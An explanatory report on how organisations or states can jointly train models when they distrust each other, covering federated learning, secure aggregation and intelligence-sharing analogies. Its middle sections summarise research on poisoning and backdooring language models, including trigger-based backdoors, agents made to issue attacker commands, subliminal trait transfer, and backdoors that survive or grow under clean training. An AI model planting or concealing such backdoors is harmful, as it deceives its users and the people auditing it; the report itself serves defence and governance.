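# Governing jointly contributed training data among partners who partly distrust each other

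## How partners pool training data and why they distrust each other

Joint training means building one machine-learning model from data that several organisations or states supply. Partners turn to it when none of them holds enough data alone. A single hospital may see too few cases of a disease to train a reliable diagnostic model, while twenty hospitals together see enough. But these organisations often cannot simply hand over their records. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lists health-privacy and data-protection law, national rules on where data may go, and intellectual property among the barriers. Partners who train a shared model this way form a coalition, and each member is called a contributor in its role as a supplier of training data.

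A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. The training program runs the model on a record, such as a scan labeled with a doctor's diagnosis, and measures the loss, which is how far the output is from the label. The program then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this across the whole dataset, usually many times. Training lowers the average loss over all records, so each record shifts the parameters somewhat differently and the finished model is a compromise among these shifts. The procedure does not test whether a record is true, and the parameters do not show afterwards which records changed them. Shi and colleagues point out that ordinary training has no mechanism for tracking the influence of particular data.

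Suppose five partners, A to E, each supply 200,000 records to a pool of one million. A to D are honest. E may be dishonest, but the others have no way of knowing in advance, so B has no more reason to trust A than to trust E.

### Why states consider pooling

For states, the case for a coalition rests mostly on fear of dependence. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is written for "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computing power but lack the scale to keep up with the United States and China alone. By the memo's figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A bridge power can buy foreign models and accept that the supplier may cut it off, copy its data or build in foreign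 values, or it can hold back from using them and fall behind. The memo proposes a partnership that pools computing power, talent and data.

The worry about cut-offs became concrete in June 2026, when the US government revoked foreign access to Anthropic's models Claude Mythos and Fable and barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions. Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment recount the episode in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) and list pooling as one strategy among several. They are more favorable to gaining leverage over a scarce link in the AI supply chain, which they find useful in almost every future they consider. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is closer to the Oxford view, arguing that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve real technological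 choice.

This depends less on data than one might expect, since Abecassis and colleagues concede that most of the data behind leading models is already public. Expert labelling and annotation are scarce, and companies pay for them privately and keep the results. Members could split that cost, add their own national datasets, and offer domestic firms licences or preferential access in return for their datasets. The memo also cites a project between the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol as a sign that countries can train models together without centralising sensitive data.

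The memo describes a partnership with shared values and a common interest in sovereignty. It treats manipulation mainly as something outsiders do, for example foreign computing providers who might tamper with a model's behaviour. It also counts the members' "differing strategic interests" as an advantage, because they make it harder for any one state to withhold the technology from the others. But those differences also give a member reasons to bias the model in its own favour. A coalition of states therefore needs a solution to the problem that A to D have with E, and its options depend heavily on how it arranges the training.

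### Five arrangements

The oldest and simplest arrangement is a central pool, in which all partners send their records to one operator, who trains the model. The operator sees every record, which makes checking easy but requires every partner to trust the operator. A variant replaces trust in the operator with trust in hardware. In *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018), partners inspect the training code, then encrypt their records and send them to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that can report which code it is running. The records are readable only inside the TEE.

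Federated learning leaves the data where it is. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for mobile phones, where people type passwords and private messages that should not be uploaded. A central server sends the current model to the participants. Each one trains it on its own data and returns an update, which is the change to the parameters. The server combines the updates into a new model, and the cycle repeats. The method works the same way among a handful of hospitals or firms, though each has more at stake. Engineers call this cross-silo federated learning.

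The rule for combining updates is federated averaging:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model's full list of parameters at the start of round $t$, and $w_{t+1}$ is the list after the round. $K$ is the number of partners, five in the example, and $k$ stands for any one of them. Partner $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ records in total, so $n_k/n$ is its share of the data. Its update, $\Delta_k$, is the parameters after its local training minus the parameters it received. The $\sum$ means that the server adds up all partners' weighted updates. McMahan and colleagues write the rule as a weighted average of the partners' models, which is equivalent because the shares add up to one. Their server also selects phones at random each round, whereas a coalition of five would normally include every partner.

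To produce $\Delta_k$, the partner repeats one small step many times:

$$w^k \leftarrow w^k - \eta\,\nabla F_k(w^k)$$

The local copy of the model is $w^k$, and $F_k$ is its average loss on partner $k$'s own records. The gradient $\nabla F_k$ measures how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the minus sign points the step in the direction that lowers the loss.

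Each partner in the example has 200,000 records and therefore a weight of 0.2. Suppose one parameter is 2.00, and A to D each return an update of +0.10 while E returns +0.05. The new value is 2.00 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 2.09. E supplies both its update and its record count. The server cannot see the records, so it accepts both numbers without checking them.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained models can produce a better model, but it fails if they start from different places. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit-recognition models trained on separate sets of 600 images. The average was far worse than either model when the two started from different random parameters, but did better than either on the full training set when they started from the same ones. The server therefore sends every partner the same model at the start of each round, so all of them, including E,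 see how the shared model develops.

Whoever runs the server also sees each update, unless the coalition adds secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals the sum of the partners' updates but no single update. Secure multi-party computation (MPC), which lets parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs, can hide the model as well. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) describes one such framework, POSEIDON, in which the partners hold shares of a decryption key and the updates always remain encrypted. After an agreed number of rounds, the partners can decrypt the model or query it while it is still encrypted.

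In a data room, visitors bring their models to an environment run by the data's owner, where they can train them but cannot take the data away. Ukraine has opened one to Britain, its first foreign partner there (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*), and up to 12 British firms may use it (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). A data room suits one owner with a lot of data and several visitors. Five equal partners would need five rooms and would have to move the model between them.

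Lastly, partners can train parts of a model separately and join them later, as Shi and colleagues do with modules that all start from one public model. The partners exchange finished modules instead of updates, so none of them has to wait for the others. Waiting is a drawback of federated learning, and Shi and colleagues attribute its limited use in language models to high synchronisation overhead and weaker results.

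| Arrangement | Who sees the raw records | Who sees the updates | Who holds the finished model | What others can check of E's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central pool | The operator; with a TEE, only the agreed code | The operator, or partly the agreed code | The operator and usually every partner | Every record, or whatever the agreed code tests |
| Federated learning | Each owner alone | The server's operator, unless secure aggregation hides them | The server's operator and every partner | E's updates at most |
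| Training under MPC | Each owner alone | Nobody but the partner that computes them | The partners jointly, encrypted until they agree to decrypt | Only what the protocol itself tests |
| Data room | The owner, and visitors as far as its rules allow | The visitor, and the owner if it monitors training | The visitor, on the owner's terms | Whatever E's room lets visitors see |
| Parts joined later | Each owner alone | Each owner, for its own part | Whoever joins the parts | E's finished part |

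In most coalitions of organisations, every member receives the trained model. *DHSA* (2022), a secure-aggregation design for such coalitions, assumes this, and Gu and colleagues describe it as the incentive to contribute. E therefore usually gets a copy that it can study for as long as it likes, whatever data it contributed.

### What a partner can do wrong

Poisoning means supplying training data or updates chosen to corrupt the model's behavior. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training samples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. Federated learning is exposed to both, because a partner can send an update that honest training on real data would never produce. The attacker may want to ruin the model for everyone or to change its output on a few selected cases.

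A backdoor is bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. NIST's example is a small square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return the label the attacker wants. The model can behave normally on images without the square, so a test on ordinary images may well miss the backdoor.

Slanting is harder to call an attack, because each record may be genuine. The contributor selects, omits or labels data so that the model favours its interests. For example, E might supply only real border incidents in which its neighbour fired first. Abecassis and colleagues make a similar criticism of the leading AI states, whose choices about what to prioritise in training data affect every application that others build on their models. The same mechanism applies when the state making the choices is a coalition partner.

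A partner may withhold records it promised, often the most valuable ones, while benefiting from everyone else's. In the extreme case, called free-riding, a member joins and contributes nothing of worth. Leakage occurs when information about one partner's records reaches somebody who should not have it. Model updates can leak information. In a simple text model described by McMahan and colleagues, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words a user typed. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software-security foundation, says that federated learning lowers the risk that all the data leaks but raises the risk that some of it does. The finished model can also leak information, and encryption during training does not prevent this. NIST warns that people who can query a model may extract facts about its training data even if the data stayed confidential throughout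 training.

Why would a partner do any of this to a model it wants to use? Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, answer with a game. $N$ competitors each try to estimate an unknown average $\mu$ by sharing what their own data suggest, and competitor $i$ ends with the estimate $\theta^i$. Its reward is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \lVert \theta^j - \mu \rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda_i \lVert \theta^i - \mu \rVert^2$$

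The first term is the average squared error of the other players, and a player gains when it grows. The second is the player's own squared error, which lowers its payoff. The weight $\lambda_i$ sets how much the player cares about its own accuracy relative to increasing the others' errors.

A partner who cheats in this game can undo the damage to its own result. Suppose the true average is 50 and each of the five partners' data also averages 50. E reports 60, so the server averages the five reports and returns 52. E knows that its extra 10 raised the average by 2, so it subtracts 2 and recovers 50, while A to D are left with 52. For a natural class of manipulations, Dorner and colleagues prove that rational players distort their contributions so strongly that joint learning becomes useless. They also show that the mildest distortions, which add random noise, amount to hiding part of one's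 data.

The result depends on that first term. It may be close to zero for two hospitals in different cities, which gain little from each other's diagnostic errors. It is plainly larger for firms selling rival products, or for states that expect to negotiate against each other. Even then, the result does not rule out honest sharing, because the same paper proposes penalties, paid between players, that make honesty the best strategy and cancel out on average when everyone is honest.

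### Curious, dishonest and colluding partners

Security researchers classify partners by what they are willing to do. An honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, partner follows the protocol but studies whatever it receives. It does not poison the data, but it may learn other partners' private information. Organisations have an obvious motive to do this, and *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Cross-Silo Federated Learning with Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) assumes that members with conflicting objectives may try to infer what data their competitors hold. A partner who cheats alone also breaks the protocol, by sending false data, false updates or nothing. Colluding partners break it together or pool what each has seen.

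The server's operator can fall into any of these groups. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) considers an operator who sends different versions of the model to different partners and learns about their data from how their updates differ. Some harm also comes from partners with no bad intent. Gu and colleagues describe negligent contributors, whose records have wrong labels, and honest ones whose computers an attacker has taken over. A to D would see the same bad records from E in each case.

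Collusion matters more in a small coalition than in a large one. Under secure aggregation, the server learns only the total of the five partners' updates. But if B, C, D and E tell the server's operator what they sent, the operator can subtract those four updates from the total to get A's. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) acknowledges that this defeats any practical scheme that computes a sum, but sets the case aside as hardly realistic when participants are many and far apart. That assumption is reasonable for a million phones, but in a coalition of five, the attack takes only four partners and the operator, and four members could easily be close to each other while the fifth is an outsider.

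A security guarantee holds only against the kind of adversary its designers assumed, and those assumptions vary widely. *DHSA* protects updates even if the server's operator colludes with all but two partners (three out of five), but it assumes that all of them follow the protocol. *No Vandalism* (2024) tolerates partners who poison the model and collude with each other, up to a set threshold, but it assumes that the server's operator colludes with nobody. *DHSA* would therefore do little for a coalition that fears E will lie, while a coalition that fears the server's operator is colluding with E should be wary of *No Vandalism*.

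### Why data hidden from partners is hidden from inspectors

All the protections against curious partners hide records or updates, which also hides them from inspectors. Gu and colleagues call this conflict between confidentiality and accountability a paradox, because a malicious contributor can use the secrecy that protects honest members to feed in bad data. When the model later makes a mistake, nobody can trace it to the records responsible.

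In federated learning, the conflict arises at two levels. The server never sees E's records, so it cannot check whether they are genuine. It could still compare E's update with those of A to D and investigate any that differs. But updates leak information about the records, so partners add secure aggregation, which hides individual updates and makes that comparison impossible too. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) states that secure aggregation "provably prevents anyone from auditing participants' data or updates". If the combined update looks odd, each of the five partners can blame another.

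Researchers have tried to work around this, most easily by testing the shared model instead of the contributions. Even that is difficult when training is fully encrypted, because the partners cannot tell whether the model is improving or when to stop. Yıldırım and colleagues therefore release occasional copies of the model with random noise added to protect the data, while training continues on the encrypted original without the noise. On a dataset of handwritten characters, their method ended with a test loss of 1.09, against 2.37 for a baseline that added noise to every update, and its estimated privacy protection was stronger. Someone inspecting a copy can see that something has gone wrong, but has no direct evidence of whose update caused it, because the individual updates stay encrypted.

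*BaFFLe* (2020) has the same limit by design. It starts from the premise that hidden updates leave participants unaccountable for what they contribute, and it checks only the combined model for backdoors, which keeps it compatible with secure aggregation. A coalition using it could reject a suspicious round without learning that E had spoiled it, and E would take part in the next round with the same 20% weight.

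A more ambitious approach is for the contributor to prove something about its data without showing it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a broad survey of the field, treats this kind of verification as separate from privacy and discusses cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware as ways to achieve it. For instance, a partner might prove that a secret input lies within a permitted range. E could still pass that test with 200,000 false records if they were all within range.

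## How much one contributor can change the shared model

If only E is dishonest among the five partners, most of the pool is good data, but that may not stop E from damaging the shared model. Experiments published since late 2025 support the view that a simple backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned records, however large the pool. If so, adding honest partners gives no protection against it. Research on poisoning long described an attacker's strength as a percentage of the training data, which implies that each honest partner who joins raises the number of records E must poison. The percentage still matters for other kinds of damage.

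### Counting bad records

The main evidence for a fixed number of poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained 72 models in all, including three for each combination of model size and number of poisoned documents.

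The backdoor was crude. It was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The team measured success by perplexity, which is low for ordinary prose and very high for gibberish. A rise of 50 after the trigger was enough to indicate noticeably broken text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents did not work. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with no visible effect on the result. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. At the 0.1% that an earlier experiment had assumed, the attack on the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

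Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They found it again in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, with a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success. This fine-tuning experiment is the closest in size to a pool of a million records.

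In that pool, 250 records are 0.125% of E's data and 0.025% of the whole, few enough for a random sample to miss. A 0.1% rule would require 1,000 records, which E could also supply easily. The two theories only come apart when the coalition grows:

| Partners with 200,000 records each | Size of pool | 250 records as a share of the pool | Records E needs if the attack takes 0.1% of the pool | Share of E's own data |
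|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 million | 0.025% | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 4 million | 0.00625% | 4,000 | 2% |
| 100 | 20 million | 0.00125% | 20,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 200 million | 0.000125% | 200,000 | 100% |

Under the percentage rule, E would have to corrupt everything it owns to attack a coalition of a thousand, but under the fixed number it needs the same 250 records as before. That figure may not apply to every coalition, because it comes from language models and documents averaging 1,680 tokens. A pool of medical scans could have a very different threshold.

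A plausible reason clean data helps so little is that honest records never contain the trigger, so the model can't learn the right response to it from them. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

Their experiments left two large gaps. They did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and they covered only simple behaviours. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of English-French models, provides some evidence that simple behaviours can be planted. It reports deliberately adding harmless language-switching triggers to the models' training data. All three sizes of model learned the triggers, the larger ones more accurately.

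A harder behaviour seems to take more poisoned text to implant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that operate a computer. Their backdoor made the agent issue an attacker's command. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A different kind of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model.

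Hu and colleagues then reduced the dose, using the weaker trigger and a single training run at each level. Success fell from 20.0% to 1.4% when the dose was cut to 2,500 documents. Souly and colleagues needed only 250, so the number required is not fixed, although their documents were longer and the total amount of text was similar. A 1.4% success rate might still be enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the agent, and at the 0.1% dose success rose with model size. Both teams used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so it is unclear how far either trend continues.

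E may also pass on poisoned data without knowing it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can get text into training sets through public discussion pages. Developers' filtering may remove some of this text, so the paper introduces a method for estimating how much gets through. Web pages that a partner contributes could therefore contain someone else's backdoor.

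All of these attacks work through training data alone. In federated learning, E could also send corrupted updates, unless the coalition limits what a single update can do.

### Where the percentage still matters

Some attackers simply want a worse model. For this kind of damage, the proportion of bad data is a much better guide. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned models alongside clean ones that were otherwise the same, and compared their performance on clean text:

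$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training tokens and $P$ is perplexity on clean text, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. $\Delta$ is the relative loss of quality, and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. Halving the poisoned share would halve the damage if $a$ were 1 and cut it to a quarter if $a$ were 2. Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth, well-behaved training problem would normally make $a$ exactly 2. Their measured values of $a$ were not whole numbers, which they attribute to the weight of rare but informative examples in language data. Both constants grew with model size.

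Honest partners protect each other here, because E's share shrinks as more of them join. General damage is also hard to hide, because it lowers the model's scores on ordinary tests.

False facts fall somewhere in between, because the honest records may contradict them. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that models given further training on mixtures of true and false statements switched to the false answer more often as the proportion of false statements rose. When at least 90% of the statements were false, models of every size switched in over 55% of cases, and a 7-billion-parameter model had the highest rate, about 64%. This suggests that a partner's share of the whole pool can be misleading. E may supply 20% of all records but nearly all of those about one border region or one rare disease, so A to D have few records on that subject to contradict it.

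In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular public training set, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that in one attack, 2,000 articles containing one million of 100 billion tokens raised the amount of harmful content by 4.8%. According to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, which reposts a press report, more than 7% of answers were harmful at that proportion, and more than 10% contained wrong information when the proportion was ten times higher.

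Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. That estimate assumes the attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training set. If a fixed number of articles were enough, the attack would cost even less, but the saving is trivial when the total is under $100. For a small coalition judging its own exposure, however, the two assumptions give very different figures. In the five-partner pool, a fixed 0.001% is only ten records, whereas a fixed 2,000 articles would be 1% of E's data. The higher figure is more believable, given that 100 documents failed to plant even a simple backdoor.

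The study also found a partial remedy: screening the models' output against a knowledge graph, a structured database of established medical relationships, caught 91.9% of the harmful content. A coalition of hospitals could do the same, but a coalition of states has no agreed database for checking disputed claims, such as who started a border incident.

### From false facts to slanted accounts

Even when a model learns a planted falsehood, the falsehood may affect its decisions less than its answers. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, further trained eight models of 0.5 to 48 billion parameters on statements that named the wrong capital for certain countries. Asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. The researchers then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick one of eight cities in a guessing game. The false capital was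 picked only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, where the model states a fact correctly but chooses as if the false version were true. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on half as many false statements, 18 choices flipped from the true capital to the false one. Twelve of them concerned facts that the model still got right when asked directly. A to D could quiz the shared model on every fact they care about, get only correct answers, and still get worse decisions from it.

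An experiment in the same paper comes closer to slanting. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts blamed arsonists and reported more than 180 arrests in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on text that included 100 passages repeating the posts, then prompted it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 stated that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 from models trained on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 from models trained on neutral text.

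Ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson, so users did not have to ask about it to get the claim. The claim appeared in seven of nine public briefings, and the model often still made it when it no longer gave the exact number. Such a result would help a state that wanted its neighbour to look like the aggressor. But the effect was unstable, with three training runs producing the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers. The posts were also false, so the result is only indirect evidence of what E could achieve by selecting genuine records.

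### Records written by another model

Partners who lack data, or whose privacy rules keep them from sharing it, may contribute synthetic records generated by a model. Inspectors can check these records for errors, but some of what the model passes on through them may be invisible to any reader.

A model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed a teacher model to prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and filtered out everything except numbers in the required format. After they fine-tuned a student model on these lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

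More dangerous traits also passed from teacher to student. One teacher, fine-tuned on insecure computer code, had developed a broad tendency to give harmful answers. A student trained on its number lists gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the controls. When the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the student's rate was about 8%, against less than 1% for controls, even though the researchers had removed wrong answers and any solution that looked suspicious before training the student.

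Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model or from closely matched ones. Their mathematical explanation shows why a common starting point matters. Suppose both models begin with the same parameters. The teacher takes one small training step, $\Delta\theta_T$, toward some trait. The student then takes a small step, $\Delta\theta_S$, toward imitating the teacher's output on any data whatsoever. They prove that

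$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T \ge 0$$

The dot is the inner product, which is positive when two steps point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite ones. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, and except in a rare borderline case it brings the student closer to the trait. The proof covers only a single small step, so it does not establish how strong the effect will be after full training.

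Other researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions given before a conversation. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when these instructions matched those used in training and in 12.9% when there were none, compared with 8.9% before training.

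A few months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after training all 160 million parameters of a small model. A common base was not necessary, though it helped a great deal. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. For models of different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests this is because much of the signal depends on how a particular model represents a trait internally, so it transfers less well to another model.

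Transfer appears to be real but unreliable, and strongest between models with the same base. A coalition can easily meet that condition by accident if its members all generate data with the same popular open model and then choose that model as the starting point for joint training. Before accepting synthetic records from E, A to D should therefore ask which model generated them and what that model was built on. Picking an unrelated base for the shared model would lower the risk but not remove it, since Tang and colleagues cite two papers in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text. E's generator could have a trait that even E has never noticed.

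### When clean data makes things worse

A to D could also train a test model on E's records alone and look for odd behaviour, but this test could miss a problem. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that records can have a stronger effect when diluted with other data than when used alone.

Researchers took 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to answer only in German. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists to the training data, the student answered in German in 72.0% of cases where a particular user name appeared in the prompt, and never without that name. In a second model, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7%. The effect also occurs without hidden signals from a teacher. An image classifier misread 9.8% of marked test digits when trained without the additional clean images,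 and 60.5% when trained with them.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean records help the model connect the behaviour to the trigger by showing what happens in the same task without the trigger. If every record contains the trigger, nothing in the data links the behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task in general. With the total held at 30,000 records, the effect peaked when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were. E's 20% share of the five-partner pool is close enough to that peak to be a concern.

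The effect was strongest when the clean records closely resembled the poisoned ones, and it still required a minimum number of poisoned records, which fits the earlier finding that 100 documents were too few. Partners who pool data for a common task will usually have records that resemble each other, so A to D should test E's data in combination with their own as well as separately.

### Whether later training removes the damage

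If the coalition cannot be sure its data is clean, it might finish by training the model on a small dataset that everyone trusts, which sometimes works. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that such training reduced a simple backdoor to 0% in one small model and below 5% in another, but that backdoors optimised to last survived it.

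Hu and colleagues gave their poisoned models three further stages of clean training: imitation of good examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the stronger backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones. False facts can also have lasting effects. Tian and Rizoiu found that later training on true statements corrected a model's direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

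Clean training can strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to consult an outside tool under the attacker's control. At first, the attack succeeded in only 0% to 0.2% of cases. The models then went through reinforcement learning that nobody had tampered with. Because the tool gave correct answers, this training rewarded the models for using it, and the attack's success rate rose to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in the training data, and to between 13% and 30% on new ones.

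A coalition that tested its model before this last stage would have found practically nothing. The tool's answers could also give the model a preference for a brand that remained even when the model no longer consulted the tool. This is close to what a partner trying to slant the model would want, and the researchers had little success in detecting the attack. Language models acting as auditors reached a precision of 4.5%, so about 21 of every 22 alarms were false.

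## How intelligence alliances handle partners who withhold or distort

Tests and later training can miss a fault that E has planted, so A to D also need a way to judge E itself. Intelligence services have faced this problem for decades, because they depend on reports from foreign partners whose sources they seldom meet and whose interests only partly match their own.

*Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, a 2007 paper by the political scientist James Igoe Walsh, describes how intelligence partners cheat, or "defect". A sender can invent or alter a report to influence the recipient's policy, hold back a true one for the same reason, or claim better sources than it has. A recipient can pass a report to a third state against the sender's wishes. It may also leak one unintentionally if a foreign spy works inside its government. Because governments mostly receive analysis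 rather than raw information, a sender can also slant the conclusions without inventing any facts. Most of these problems, including slanting, have close equivalents in a training coalition.

Secrecy makes withholding and distortion hard to detect. Agencies rarely reveal their sources, even to other agencies of the same government, so a sender can make one up at little risk. Secrecy also protects a cheat who gets caught, because a state that publicly accuses its partner has to disclose what the two were sharing. Many scholars of international cooperation expect states to keep their word to protect their reputations, but that works only if others can learn who broke it. Hospitals could face the same difficulty, since B might have to show its own patients' records to the rest of the coalition to prove that E's records are wrong.

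### Control by a dominant state

Walsh's remedy is a hierarchy in which one state takes the right to interpret the agreement, inspect its partners' work and punish defection, and gives them money, protection or intelligence in return. He expects states to accept this when both sides gain a lot from sharing, defection would do serious damage, and the dominant state can monitor and enforce the agreement without excessive effort. If a partner is unlikely to cheat, supervision is not worth the effort. Specialisation raises both the gains and the risks of sharing. When one state photographs a country's military sites and another runs agents in its government, each gets a fuller picture, but neither can easily replace or check what the other supplies.

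His clearest evidence comes from West Germany. Reinhard Gehlen had headed the German army's intelligence on the eastern front, and after the Second World War he rebuilt his operation under American supervision. The Gehlen Organization questioned refugees from the east and later ran most of the German-staffed listening posts. The Americans valued its work but feared that Soviet agents had penetrated it, and that West Germany might accept neutrality in exchange for reunification. They therefore financed much of the organisation, set its targets, placed CIA officers in every department and received all its reports. They also insisted on knowing who worked there, which caused friction with Gehlen. These controls lasted until shortly after West Germany joined NATO in 1955.

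The Americans made concessions too. They eventually stopped insisting on thorough checks for Nazi war criminals, and dozens of Gehlen's staff had served in the Gestapo or the SD, the intelligence service of the SS. A dominant partner may overlook a lot about its supplier if it needs the data badly enough.

Britain got much lighter treatment because its interests were closer to America's and its intelligence overlapped more with what the Americans already had. Walsh still finds elements of hierarchy in UKUSA, the two countries' postwar agreement. The United States paid a larger share of the costs, and its staff at British sites had direct access to most of the raw signals intelligence (intercepted communications). His evidence here is weaker because the agreement was still secret when he wrote, so he had to infer much of its content from an earlier wartime agreement.

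Power alone could also explain the difference between the two cases, since the United States occupied West Germany and could dictate terms. Walsh replies that the Americans could have built their own agency there but chose to pay for a German one and share expensive facilities with it. This is a fair point, but two cases cannot show which explanation is right, because West Germany was both the less trusted partner and the weaker one.

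A coalition of middle powers would probably meet the first two conditions and fail the third. None of its members is rich enough to pay the others to accept inspection, and they would be joining partly to escape dependence on a dominant state. Hierarchy is better suited to a group of small hospitals around a large one that supplies most of the money and computing power.

### Trust between services

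Other scholars think Walsh's approach overstates control. Tuinier, Zaalberg and Rietjens (2022), in *The Social Ties that Bind*, argue that one-sided relationships are rare and that social ties explain more cooperation than most researchers assume. In the early Cold War, the Dutch domestic security service took large sums from the CIA but still flatly refused some of its requests. Control also takes considerable resources, and no service can calculate exactly what it will gain or lose from a partner. Services therefore judge each other by reputation, professional standards and shared traits, which can sustain a relationship even when national interests conflict.

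*Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) draws on more than 35 interviews with officials and finds that personal relationships often get information through when official systems do not. Byman attributes much of the success of the Five Eyes, the partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to decades of joint work and staff exchanges.

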